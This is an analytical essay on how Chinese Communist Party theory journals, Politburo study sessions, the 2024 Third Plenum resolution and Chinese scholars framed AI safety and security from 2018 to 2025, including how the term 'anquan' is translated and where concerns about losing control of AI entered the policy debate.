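# AI security in Chinese Communist Party theory journals, 2018 to 2025

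## The three publications and the 2018 Politburo session on AI

*Qiushi*, *Study Times* and *Guangming Daily* are Chinese publications in which officials and scholars explain Communist Party policy to cadres (party and government officials) and intellectuals. Since late 2018 they have published articles on what China can gain from artificial intelligence (AI), what could go wrong, and how the state should govern it. These articles draw on only a few short party texts. The first is the official report of a session on AI held on 31 October 2018 by the Politburo, the two dozen or so leaders at the top of the party, and chaired by General Secretary Xi Jinping. The Central Committee, the larger body that elects the Politburo, called for AI safety oversight in July 2024, and the Politburo held a second session on AI in April 2025.

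The articles matter because the party does not publish transcripts of Politburo meetings. To understand what the leadership means by a phrase such as "safe, reliable and controllable", outsiders have only the official report and what officials and scholars are willing to publish under their own names.

### Who runs them, who writes and who reads

*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Central Committee's theoretical journal, carries the most authority of the three. Its Chinese edition comes out on the first and sixteenth of each month. The journal replaced *Red Flag* in July 1988, according to *Qiushi* (2026), a profile by State Media Monitor, a project that tracks government control of the media. The Central Party School, which trains senior officials, ran the journal for a year before the Central Committee took it over directly. Publishing Xi's texts is one of its core tasks, and the editors often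 assemble them from speeches he gave over several years. Party secretaries in the provinces organise subscriptions as a political duty, and party dues and public budgets cover much of the cost, so circulation doesn't show how many people want to read it.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that translates Chinese policy writing, notes in its *Original Source* entry on *Qiushi* that provincial and ministerial leaders write many of the articles. Each issue of the separate English edition pairs an article by Xi with supporting pieces, according to China Daily's *Subscription* notice (2025).

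*Study Times* is the newspaper of the Central Party School. It dates from September 1999 and is aimed at cadres at all levels and intellectuals, according to the website masthead above Hsiung's *传统文化是独特战略资源* (2016), a book excerpt on Xi and traditional culture. The masthead gives Monday as the publication day, although the issue below it is dated a Thursday; the paper now comes out on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. In its *Original Source* entry on the paper, CSIS describes the content as authoritative analysis of party directives and of major theoretical and practical issues. CSIS lists pieces by Qu Qingshan, one of the party's top theorists, by the head of the commission that oversees state-owned enterprises, and by Xiang Haoyu, a think-tank fellow who sorts China's diplomatic partnerships into types.

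*Guangming Daily* is a national daily for intellectuals and people who work in education, science and culture. The China Democratic League, one of the small parties the Communist Party recognises, founded it in 1949. The Central Committee took it over in 1982, and the party's Central Publicity Department manages it today, according to State Media Monitor's *Guangming Daily* (2025). The paper reports a print circulation above one million. Officials, academics and analysts write for it, and copies go to government bodies, enterprises and state universities, according to CSIS's *Original Source* entry on the paper.

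Guangming Daily is best known for an article of 11 May 1978, "Practice is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth", which helped to start the debate that preceded China's reform era. The Central Party School's internal journal had carried the text a day earlier, after the senior official Hu Yaobang had reviewed it. State Media Monitor concludes that the newspaper was serving a realignment already under way inside the party.

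### From a lecture to a signed article

A policy line on a subject like AI can start at a collective study session, where the Politburo hears an expert lecture and the General Secretary then speaks. Under Xi, the Politburo has held a session roughly every six weeks, typically in the afternoon after a full meeting, according to a translator's note in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Besides informing the leaders, the sessions are used to send signals to lower officials, build consensus among the leaders, help carry out policy, and promote the leaders' own image, according to the scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted in *Translation* (2018) by the translation project DigiChina.

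After the meeting, the state news agency Xinhua publishes a readout, which is the official news report of a closed party meeting and usually its only public record. Newspapers cannot always choose whether to carry Xinhua's texts. *Speaking with One Voice*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, matched more than a thousand leaked propaganda directives against millions of newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 and found patterns of coordinated publication. A text from the central authorities can therefore appear across the country within days, even if no editor judged it newsworthy.

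The signed articles come last, and explain what each phrase they take from the readout requires, and of whom. A reading list from May 2025 suggests how these texts rank. Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) required staff and students to read the readout of the second AI session. It listed as optional an article by the computer scientist Gao Wen on how to understand Xi's statements about AI, although Gao had lectured to the Politburo at the first session.

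*Valedictory*, Miller's essay on how to analyse Chinese leadership politics, explains why the public articles tend to sound alike. The party has long used two kinds of publication. Restricted internal ones bring competing views to the leaders before they decide, while public ones explain the line and rally support for it afterwards. All three publications here are public, so readers mostly see the line after it has been settled.

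Because the language is so uniform, small changes in wording are easy to notice. Miller gives the example of the "four modernizations", a slogan that for years always put agriculture first and industry second. In February 1981 the media suddenly reversed the two everywhere, without explanation. Outsiders couldn't say why, but the change was plainly deliberate. Readers can look for similar changes in the party's stock phrases about AI.

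It also matters who signs an article. A serving minister runs an organisation that drafts rules, spends money and has to account for its work, so a minister's article shows which tasks the ministry treats as its own and what it would like to do next. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in *Qiushi* about the holistic view of national security ten years after Xi introduced the doctrine in 2014. It holds that security covers many fields, including politics, the economy, technology and data. According to CSIS's summary, Chen counted the 2020 security law for Hong Kong and a wider body of security legislation among the achievements, and called for more technological self-reliance and better defences against sanctions.

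A professor's article cannot commit a ministry to anything, but it can show which arguments the editors are willing to print, and it occasionally contains an idea before any official has adopted it. Miller leaves open how much political weight such writing carries. Specialists may be restating the Party line, expressing a view that some leaders share, or promoting their own ideas, much as American academics do in *Foreign Affairs*.

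Neither kind of article is proof of policy. A minister may be seeking a larger role, or may be repeating a formula because ministers are expected to, and the decision that counts comes later, in a regulation, a budget or a new office. Foreign readers have often overlooked this distinction. *CASS Scholar* (2005), a note by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, discusses a *Study Times* article by a media researcher. It notes that the *People's Daily* website also carried the article and concludes that its views could fairly be taken as the party's own. The note also calls the article confusing, so the commission should perhaps have been more cautious. CSIS uses a better test when it considers a text for translation, asking whether the author restates the official line or offers a new argument that might influence policy.

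### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose. In the 2018 readout, DigiChina translated the party's standard phrase for what AI should be, 安全、可靠、可控, as "secure, reliable, and controllable". When Xi used the same phrase in 2025, CSET translated it as "safety, reliability, and controllability". In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 session, the editor remarks that a translation of the term is rarely perfect and varies with context.

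Translating *anquan* as "security" or "safety" changes what the party appears to be worried about. An English reader will take "secure AI" to mean systems that outsiders cannot tamper with or cut off, and "safe AI" to mean systems that do not themselves cause harm. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes a range of meanings for *anquan*, from the cybersecurity of AI models, through the control of politically sensitive content, to the extreme risks that "AI safety" usually suggests abroad. Where the context does not make the meaning clear, Sheehan writes "safety/security".

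Context is less helpful for working out what an official means by *anquan* because the holistic view of national security already counts technology and data as fields of security. An official who uses the word about an AI system can mean the system's effect on the state, its dependence on foreign chips, its behaviour, or all of these.

### The session of 31 October 2018

The Politburo held its first study session on AI a little over a year after the government published its New Generation AI Development Plan. Earlier the same day, the Politburo had met to discuss the slowing economy, which AI might help speed up. Gitter, Bowie and Callan (2018), in *Weekly Report 2|4 10.27.2018-11.2.2018*, quote the Politburo's admission at that meeting that "downward pressure on the economy is growing to some extent", at a time of trade pressure from the United States.

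Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave the lecture. He also served on an expert committee that advised on carrying out the 2017 plan. The readout records only that he explained the issue and offered opinions and suggestions, not whether he discussed risk. Outsiders know more about a lecture that another computer scientist, Tan Tieniu, gave to the standing committee of the national legislature, because its text is public and available in translation as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018).

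Nearly all of the readout is about Xi's speech, and most of the speech is about development. Xi called AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, one that pulls other technologies along behind it, and an "important strategic handhold" in global competition over science and technology. From there, in DigiChina's translation, the goals follow in three blocks:

- **Research.** China should be in the front rank of AI theory, send scientists into the "no man's land" beyond the current frontier, and keep the core technologies in its own hands. Xi named the country's large stock of data and its huge market as advantages, and asked for more training of talent.
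- **Industry.** AI should raise productivity across the economy as it moves from rapid growth to "high-quality development". Xi wanted leading AI companies, and AI at work in farming, manufacturing and services alike.
- **Daily life and government.** The list covers schools, medicine, housing, transport and care for the elderly, then smart cities, government decision-making and public security.

The two-sentence passage on risk comes near the end of the third block, just after the uses of AI in government. In the first sentence, Xi called for stronger "analysis and prevention of potential risks in the development of AI", for protection of the people's interests and national security, and for AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable". In the second, he asked for research on the legal, ethical and social issues that AI raises, and for laws, institutions and ethical principles to ensure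 its "healthy development". The readout ends with Xi telling cadres to study the technology.

In the English translation, these two sentences take up about 75 of the roughly 1,000 words on Xi's speech, and the sentence that mentions risk accounts for about half of those. It doesn't name a particular risk, give an example or assign the work to a ministry.

The 2018 passage on risk is short, but its length alone does not show indifference. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety, point out in DigiChina's *Forum* that high-level party documents often deal with safety in a sentence or two. The passage was ordinary by that standard. It was also easy for observers at the time to miss. The official English report, Cao's *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (2018), opens with economic growth, and the summary by Gitter and colleagues covers competition and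 core technologies but omits the risk passage.

### What "safe, reliable and controllable" meant in 2018

Sheehan argues that when senior leaders used this phrase over the years, the context pointed more to national security and sovereign control over AI than to the technical safety of the systems. Readers can test this claim against the 2018 readout, which shows the phrase in context.

The wording supports him on national security. The Chinese sentence uses *anquan* in "national security" and again, a few characters later, in "safe, reliable and controllable". A cadre reading it would naturally connect the two, and DigiChina's choice of "secure" fits.

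It takes more inference to read the phrase as a reference to sovereign control. Xi demanded that China keep core AI technologies in its own hands, but that was two paragraphs earlier, in the block on research, and the readout does not connect the demand to the phrase. The party also has a more exact term for freedom from foreign suppliers, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), roughly "indigenous and controllable", which the risk sentence does not use. The sentence that follows is about law, ethics and society, which have little to do with who makes the chips. The phrase therefore probably covered harm to the public as well as threats to the state, though the readout does not specify what harm.

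The evidence best supports Sheehan on technical safety. The readout doesn't mention testing AI systems, accidents, or loss of control, which is the risk that a system acts in ways its developers and operators can no longer correct or stop. Xi listed "autonomous operation" alongside deep learning among the new characteristics of AI, with no sign of concern.

In 2021, Gao Wen co-authored a paper on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities at or above human level. According to Sheehan, Gao and his co-authors warned that a system able to improve itself repeatedly could far surpass human intelligence, and that the result would be catastrophic without sufficient countermeasures. Whether Gao gave the Politburo a similar warning in 2018 is unknown.

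## Articles from late 2018 to the Third Plenum of July 2024

The three publications have only two confirmed articles on AI and security from the years between the first Politburo session on AI and the Third Plenum, the Central Committee's meeting of July 2024. Li Chunyan wrote in *Study Times* about ChatGPT and China's image abroad, and a June 2024 article on *Guangming Daily*'s theory website discussed AI and "cultural security". No *Qiushi* article is confirmed, though the computer scientist Tan Tieniu may have published an essay there in early 2019 on AI's history, present and future.

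The three publications almost certainly printed more than these two articles, which are too few to determine which risks the publications left out. Similar texts from other outlets give a better idea of which arguments were circulating. The most comprehensive of these is a lecture by Tan.

### Tan Tieniu's lecture to the legislature

Tan, a computer vision specialist, was deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences when he addressed the standing committee of the national legislature in October 2018. He twice calls for the "secure, controllable, and reliable" development of AI. The same phrase, with two words swapped, appears in the readout of the Politburo session at the end of that month, which Tan does not mention. Experts were apparently using the phrase before Xi's speech made it standard.

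The lecture follows a structure common among Chinese experts who work close to the state. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati and Creemers (2024) comment on four other Chinese texts, in which Rogier Creemers, who teaches at Leiden University, finds three steps. The writers study the features of a new technology, diagnose its possible benefits and risks, and then prescribe what the authorities should do, in line with the party's existing goals. Tan begins with Xi's words and then takes all three steps.

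Tan begins with a letter that Xi sent to an AI conference in Shanghai that September, about better public services and city management. He then turns to the country's tasks, which include carrying out the government's 2017 AI plan and avoiding a "digital gap". As Tan describes it, the letter shows that Xi cares about AI but does not set these tasks. Xi's interest gives Tan room to say what he himself thinks needs doing.

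Tan divides the history of AI into six periods and blames several slumps on unrealistic goals. He distinguishes specialised AI, which does one kind of task, from general AI, which could do many. He writes that specialised systems could already match professional stenographers at speech recognition and doctors at diagnosing skin cancer, while general AI was still in its "starting phase".

Because Tan thought general AI was a long way off, he counted among the public's misconceptions the ideas that AI was about to overtake human intelligence completely and that robots would rule the world within 30 years. The dangers he took seriously were mostly legal and social. He asked whether the law should recognise AI systems as persons, after a motion in the European Parliament to create "electronic persons" and Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to a robot. He also mentioned privacy, copyright in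 what AI produces, discrimination, and traffic rules for driverless cars.

Tan lists "loss of control over security" among the dangers but does not explain it. He is unlikely to mean AI systems that nobody can stop, a later worry that the phrase resembles, because he dismisses the idea of robot rule.

Tan writes far more about how far China lagged behind the United States in AI. China had 1,040 AI companies and the United States had 2,039. By his count, China had produced 248 high-quality papers on central AI topics, compared with 1,325 from the United States. No Chinese company was among the world's top ten makers of AI chips. The American ban on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm, had shown the danger of relying on imported chips and software.

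The lecture ends with eight recommendations, six of them mainly about development and competition. In those six, Tan calls for realistic goals; stronger basic research; an "independent and controllable" supply of chips and software; closer cooperation among the army, government, companies and universities; more training; and exports of affordable AI to poorer countries. In the passage on chips and software, he also calls for security testing of AI systems, which the Politburo readout does not mention.

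The remaining two recommendations are about risk. One is for China to write AI laws and build a "robust, open, and transparent" system of supervision. The other is to study how AI could affect national security, employment, ethics and privacy, and to teach the public enough science to overcome its "panic towards AI".

Tan wants laws mainly for economic reasons. He says that rule-making in China was lagging and could become a major constraint on the next stage of AI development. This was a sensible argument to make to legislators who had just heard how far behind China was, but it gives the state no reason to accept slower development in exchange for safety.

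*人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策*, an article on AI ethics by Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2021), appeared in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It proposed a system of governance made up of education reform, ethical norms, technical support, legal regulation and international cooperation.

### The official prompts of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and new party and government texts on AI followed within months. In spring 2023 the Politburo mentioned general AI, which Tan had said was still far off. On 30 May Xi chaired a meeting of the party's National Security Commission, and a statement issued afterwards warned of the risks from advances in AI, according to the Associated Press article *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023).

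The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* reports that the meeting asked for better "security governance" of internet data and AI, and for the protection of political security. The Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* (2023) quotes a longer passage from the *Beijing Youth Daily* about assessing potential risks, safeguarding the people's interests and national security, and keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable. Nearly all of this is in the 2018 readout, so either the meeting repeated the old sentence or the *Beijing Youth Daily* was reminding its readers of it.

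The setting had changed more than the wording. Xi had mentioned the risks of AI late in his 2018 speech. Now they came up at a meeting on national security, together with political security, which in party usage means above all the security of the party's own rule.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued interim rules for generative AI that July, three months after publishing a draft. The rules do not address extreme risks such as losing control of advanced systems, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*.

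In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles addressed to other governments. Backer (2024), in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案*, a blog post on how China explains its approach to AI governance, reprints the text. The initiative gave writers much more to work with than the two sentences on risk from 2018. In it, China:

- adds fairness to the goals of safety, reliability and controllability
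- wants AI to remain "always under human control" and proposes a system for testing and grading its risks
- opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread false information or interfere in other countries' affairs
- warns of misuse by terrorists and organised criminals
- objects to countries that block the global AI supply chain, a complaint that fits American limits on chip exports.

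### ChatGPT as a propaganda tool

Li Chunyan's article in *Study Times* treats ChatGPT mainly as a tool for influencing foreign opinion. The article came out on a Friday, probably in early January 2024. Jane Cai describes it in the South China Morning Post report *Beijing must harness AI to boost China’s image on the ‘global stage’* but does not mention Li's job title.

Li expects AI-generated content to bring "profound changes" to international communication. Li warns that foreign media, already good at setting the terms of debate, will use AI to get better at it, and that generated text has "value defects". Li recommends that Chinese media learn to use the tools, aim their messages at foreign audiences more precisely and "tell China stories well", while their editors check content more strictly.

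Cai also reports that Li wants propaganda officials to be "more cautious about censoring" what AI produces. This probably means that officials should vet the output more carefully, since Li also asks editors to strengthen their scrutiny, though the phrase alone could be a request for less censorship.

The phrase of Xi's that this article draws on probably comes from propaganda policy and not from the 2018 session on AI. As Cai notes, Xi told Politburo members in 2019 to use AI in gathering, producing and distributing news, and to "harness algorithms" with the party's mainstream values. Li's advice to adopt the technology and then correct its values closely matches this instruction.

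Li does not seem to consider that stricter controls could make the tools worse at arguing China's case abroad. When South China Morning Post reporters put political questions to several Chinese chatbots, the chatbots avoided the questions or sent them for a security review. Such a system is unlikely to embarrass an editor, but it will not be much use for persuading foreign audiences.

### AI as a guard in *Guangming Daily*

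The 23 June 2024 article on *Guangming Daily*'s theory website is about how AI can protect cultural security, meaning the security of the nation's culture and values. Chinascope's short English summary, *Guangming Daily: The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Security Governance*, does not name the author.

The article opens with a list of AI's characteristics, from deep learning and human-machine collaboration to "autonomous control". Xi used much the same list at the 2018 Politburo session. The article's account of the technology's features, the first of Creemers's three steps, therefore comes almost entirely from Xi.

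The author, however, sees the danger in what people publish and share, not in AI, and recommends using AI to monitor it. AI systems can collect material from the internet and social media, track how it spreads, and flag problems early. According to the article, by the end of 2023 AI systems in China could monitor about 100,000 pieces of "sensitive information" related to cultural security every day, and dealt with roughly 80 per cent of them in time.

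Chinascope does not say who produced these figures or what counts as sensitive, so they are weak evidence of how well the monitoring works. They suggest that the author judges the system by how much material it catches and how fast. The summary does not cover material flagged by mistake, or what happens to the people who posted it. The full article may also discuss the risks of AI itself.

Li and the *Guangming Daily* author both write about using AI to defend the party's values, Li abroad and the other author at home. Neither asks whether AI systems could become hard to control.

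### Scholars explain the global initiative

Xi's October 2023 initiative prompted a round of commentary. The five essays Backer reprints appeared between January and June 2024 on the China Social Sciences Network, a website for academics, so none comes from the three publications. They are still useful for comparison because they explain a leader's text in the same way and cover risk more fully than Li does.

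Lang Ping, who directs national security research at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, sorts risks by whether someone caused the harm on purpose, whether the threat is objective or partly reflects a country's own weakness, and how important the interests at stake are. The response depends on all three. Lang thinks technical measures are enough to prevent accidental harm but not deliberate harm. A country with strong defences may not experience a risk as a threat, so Lang advises building up "security capabilities", after which a country can "embrace risks" instead of fearing them.

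This is a reasonable way to think about fake news or data theft, where defenders learn from each attack, but it is less convincing for dangers that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, is more careful and argues that people should regard a risk as high if they cannot predict it. Li would examine risks separately in the technology, its applications, the rules and society as a whole, and wants standards and technical evaluation, with particular attention to content.

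Quan Yan, a professor of journalism in Guangzhou, argues that developers keep the profits from AI while society bears much of the harm, a point missing from the other essays. Quan calls for ways to check how algorithms work and for international standards on autonomous weapons and general AI.

The other two essays mostly praise the initiative. Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, contrasts it with the exclusive "small circles" of the United States and its allies. Fei Yanying and Zhao Kai, of Dalian University of Technology, find "seven major" modes of thinking and "six insistences" in the initiative, which is about a dozen paragraphs long. They also claim that it avoids both strict regulation that would harm innovation and weak regulation that would lead to disorder, but they do not explain how a regulator would tell when rules are too strict or too weak.

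### What was new after ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, writers worried about national security as well as jobs, ethics and privacy. Dependence on foreign technology was already one of Tan's main concerns in 2018. The problem later looked more serious, and ChatGPT was only part of the cause. In *被重塑的世界?*, an academic journal article on ChatGPT and national security, Huang and Yao expect generative AI to divide the world into "haves and have-nots". Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, notes that such pessimism became more common after Washington restricted exports of AI chips to China.

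Jobs were a concern in both periods, though never the main one. Tan wanted research on employment, but he also hoped that AI would make up for China's shrinking workforce. Creemers says that Huang and Yao list mass unemployment among the possible effects of ChatGPT.

Worries about data widened from personal privacy to state secrets. In 2018 Tan wrote about personal information. Huang and Yao feared that ChatGPT, which needs large amounts of data, could also expose sensitive government information. In November 2023 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a list of AI risks. According to Vanessa Cai's *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology*, the list covered data leaks, data manipulation, cyberattacks, and effects on the economy and the military.

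The clearest change is in how the articles discuss AI-generated content. Tan mentioned a foreign report on how malicious use of AI could threaten political security, but he discussed AI-generated content as a question of ownership. After ChatGPT's release, Li Chunyan worried about the values in such content, Lang about fake news, and Huang and Yao about Western governments that could use it to manipulate opinion in China. The party had long worked to control information. A chatbot that could produce unlimited text made that task larger and was easy to explain to cadres.

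Loss of control over AI also entered the Chinese debate in 2023, mostly outside the theory journals. At a technology forum in Beijing that May, Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, called for measures to prevent it. Concordia AI knows of no earlier public mention of the risk by the head of a major Chinese technology company. At the UN Security Council, the Chinese ambassador Zhang Jun said he wanted to ensure that "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments".

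Zeng Yi, a government adviser on AI, went further at the same UN meeting and spoke of a risk of human extinction. He argued that people had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and that finding a solution could take decades. If he is right, Lang's confidence in technical measures against accidental harm is misplaced, because the measures for this risk do not yet exist. Zeng works at the same institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as Tan, who in 2018 had treated the idea of robots taking over as a misconception.

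Zeng also expressed the warning about catastrophe in the party's vocabulary. *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (Zeng, 2023), published on the *Global Times*'s English-language site, calls for global safeguards so that humanity can use AI while ensuring its "steady and healthy development". The phrase "healthy development" comes from the 2018 readout.

A group of legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a draft AI law in August 2023. It would require developers of the riskiest systems to get a government permit, and providers to ensure that a person could take over at any point. The draft had no official status, but it translated concerns about control into duties that a regulator could check.

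In May 2024, two months before the Third Plenum, the American journal *Science* published an article on managing extreme AI risks co-written by Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, according to the university's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024). The case for taking extreme risks seriously therefore had prominent Chinese supporters, but there is no confirmed article from *Qiushi*, *Study Times* or *Guangming Daily* that put it to cadres before the plenum met.

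## The Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight and how it was explained

In July 2024 the Central Committee told officials to build a system for dealing with AI's risks, not just to pay attention to them. The resolution of its Third Plenum, held from 15 to 18 July, contains the clause 建立人工智能安全监管制度, officially translated as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". According to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, the resolution has 300 reform measures to be achieved by 2029, so the oversight systems are due by then too.

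The official translators chose "safety" for *anquan* and "oversight" for *jianguan* (监管), a word that covers both supervision and regulation. Sheehan offers a more literal version, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, a partial translation of the party's study guide, uses "AI safety" for the clause in an entry's heading and "AI security" in the entry's first sentence, although the Chinese term is the same. "Oversight" is the mildest of these choices, but a cadre reading the Chinese would expect rules and someone to enforce them.

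No article in *Qiushi*, *Study Times* or *Guangming Daily* between the plenum and March 2025 has been confirmed as explaining the clause. The three publications almost certainly printed some, since explaining resolutions to cadres is a large part of their work, but the risks their writers stressed and the tools they proposed remain unknown. The study guide, officials' statements and essays in other outlets give some idea of how people inside the system understood the task.

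### A place among public dangers

The clause on AI safety is in article 51 of the resolution, on "public security governance". This is one of four articles in Part XIII, on national security. Article 50 covers the national security system as a whole, article 52 covers crime, petitions and neighbourhood-level governance, and article 53 covers foreign sanctions and interests abroad. "Public security" here translates 公共安全, which means the protection of the public from dangers such as floods and factory accidents, and has little to do with the police.

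Article 51 starts with emergency response and disaster relief, then moves on to workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biological hazards. Its last sentence covers cybersecurity and AI together.

Generative AI appears in article 40, on governing cyberspace, which calls for better "mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence", next to measures on online content, public opinion and the protection of children. Sheehan concludes with confidence that the clause in article 51 does not refer to what generative AI writes. The evidence for this is good, because the drafters dealt with content separately in article 40.

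The study guide also gives a reason to doubt that the clause is mainly about dependence on foreign suppliers. It discusses chips and basic software under a question on supply chains, where it uses the more exact term "independent controllability".

Sheehan also infers from the neighbouring items that the party had large-scale threats in mind, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. This is plausible but less certain, because Article 51 covers routine hazards as well as catastrophes. Food inspectors, for example, spend more time on poor hygiene than on mass poisonings. Oversight on that model could mean routine product checks for ordinary AI systems.

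### The study guide's answer

Two party publishing houses compiled the study guide, one under the propaganda department and the other under the department that manages officials' careers. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI says Xi and other top leaders co-edited the official study materials, which would give them more weight. CSIS credits only teams at the publishing houses, and the two descriptions may refer to different books.

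Question 97 asks why China needs the new system. The answer first repeats the "lead goose" phrase and the sentence on risk from the 2018 Politburo session, then calls AI security an important part of the holistic view of national security. Two questions earlier, the guide lists sixteen fields that the doctrine covers, from politics to the polar regions, and AI isn't one of them. The list is open-ended, so the omission isn't a contradiction, but it suggests that AI's place in the doctrine was still fairly new.

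The compilers first argue that AI is developing fast, and they describe large models and generative AI as a breakthrough in general AI. They say AI may change employment, disturb law and ethics, invade privacy and challenge "the norms of international relations". Tan had already covered all but the last of these risks in his 2018 lecture. The compilers also warn of "unpredictable" risks but do not mention loss of control, or AI that helps someone build a weapon, so their list is rather mild for a clause that the Central Committee had put beside disaster relief.

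The compilers say China should learn from the "profound lessons" of places that chose "development first, governance later", probably a reference to countries that industrialised first and cleaned up pollution later. They want governance to proceed alongside development, and they tell cadres to abandon growth "at the expense of safety". They also say officials should look for loopholes and blind spots in every "disruptive innovation" and deal with them promptly.

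Tan had wanted AI laws mainly to help the industry. The study guide accepts that some growth is not worth having, which is a reason to regulate even when regulation reduces growth. It does not specify how much growth to give up or who would decide.

The remaining argument is that China needs oversight at home partly so that other countries will listen to it. The compilers mention American safety standards, European regulation and Britain's AI summit, and want China to help lead global governance along the lines of Xi's 2023 initiative. They also object to "walled gardens" in AI. The Chinese term, 小院高墙, means "small yard, high fence", the phrase Washington uses for its own technology controls.

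Question 97 then ends with no concrete measures, such as a law, test or licence, and no responsible ministry or timetable. The format does not explain the omission, because the guide's entry on social credit also addresses why a system is necessary but ends with five measures, beginning with legislation. Perhaps the ministries had not yet agreed on what to do about AI, or the compilers did not want to commit them to anything. According to China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), commentators also complained that the resolution as a whole contained few specifics.

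### How much regulation development can bear

Officials and scholars outside the three publications supplied some of the missing detail but disagreed on what mattered most. A *People's Daily* opinion piece that Sheehan describes came closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers abroad. It stressed the risks of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology" and how to keep general-purpose models controllable. This is laboratory work that would not slow AI developers down.

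Zhuang Rongwen, head of the internet regulator, put development first in an interview with Xinhua on 12 August 2024. According to the summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he began with home-grown large models and computing power, moved on to applications, and then promised to maintain "bottom lines" for safety and security by developing standards. He was discussing the resolution's plans for cyberspace, so the interview does not show that his agency had been given responsibility for the system in article 51.

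In *人工智能立法*, an academic article on what China can learn from the European Union's AI Act, legal scholars Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) recommend a clear safety floor. They want it partly to guard against *fan anquanhua* (泛安全化), the tendency to treat everything as a security matter, which they think could harm innovation. They propose a law with general and specific provisions, enforcement shared between central and local government, and controls that vary with how people use a system.

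Xu and Zhang could probably accept the study guide's principle of governing AI while developing it, but they and the guide's compilers differ over which mistake is more likely. The compilers warn against sacrificing safety for growth, while Xu and Zhang warn against security rules that hold back development. A fixed minimum standard would help with both problems, but only if it is specific enough for companies to know when they have met it.

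Ng reports that a senior official at the legislature preferred to apply existing rules flexibly and try out policies locally rather than pass a national law at once. In March 2025 the legislature's standing committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

The scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who drafted an unofficial AI law in 2023 published a third version on 29 March 2025, which is summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. The draft has the least official standing of the texts discussed here, but it proposes the most specific tools. It keeps the licences for high-risk uses and adds protection for whistleblowers, such as people who report distorted security assessments. It would also require the government to review its AI rules regularly and change or drop any that hinder innovation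 or compromise safety.

Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of the party's top seven leaders, denied that safety and development conflict. At Davos in January 2025 he compared AI to a car on a motorway, whose driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. The comparison suits measures that prevent accidents that would turn the public against AI. It applies less well to a licensing rule that delays a new model by six months while American companies release theirs. Sheehan notes that in such cases Chinese policy advisers often quote an old party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

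Most of the early detail came from voluntary measures. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024, identifies national guidance and voluntary standards as the areas that changed most notably that year. In September 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published an AI safety framework. Its January 2025 draft plan maps 24 current and future standards and, according to Concordia AI, includes planned work on loss of control, model testing and the safety of AI agents. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a set of safety commitments. They agreed to fund safety teams and test their systems rigorously, but no one can penalise them for failing to do so.

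The legislature later paired AI with cybersecurity, as article 51 had. In October 2025 it amended the existing Cybersecurity Law with an article on AI that supports research and computing power and calls for stronger risk monitoring and safety oversight, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

### The Politburo session of 28 February 2025

The Politburo returned to article 51 in February 2025, at a study session on the "Peaceful China Initiative", the party's programme for public order and safety. Li Yan, a vice president of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, gave the lecture. (The security researcher Li Yan, who wrote about Xi's global initiative in 2024, is a different person.) CSIS published a translation of the readout as *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Unwavering Implementation of the Holistic Approach to National Security*.

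Xi asked for stronger work on disaster relief, industrial safety, food and drug safety, cybersecurity and "artificial intelligence security". Article 51 lists the same items in the same order, but also includes biological hazards. Concordia AI takes the session as a sign that Xi considers AI safety a critical part of national security. A mention at the end of a five-item list is weak evidence for that. The session does show that AI's inclusion in the resolution was deliberate, since Xi kept it in the list seven months later.

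Xi also wanted all public safety work to shift from reacting to events to preventing them. For AI, prevention could mean testing a model before its release, though this is not explicit in the readout. Xi told officials that development is "a hard truth", a slogan of Deng Xiaoping's, and that security is one too. This puts security on the same level as development, but the readout has no guidance for officials on what to do when the two conflict.

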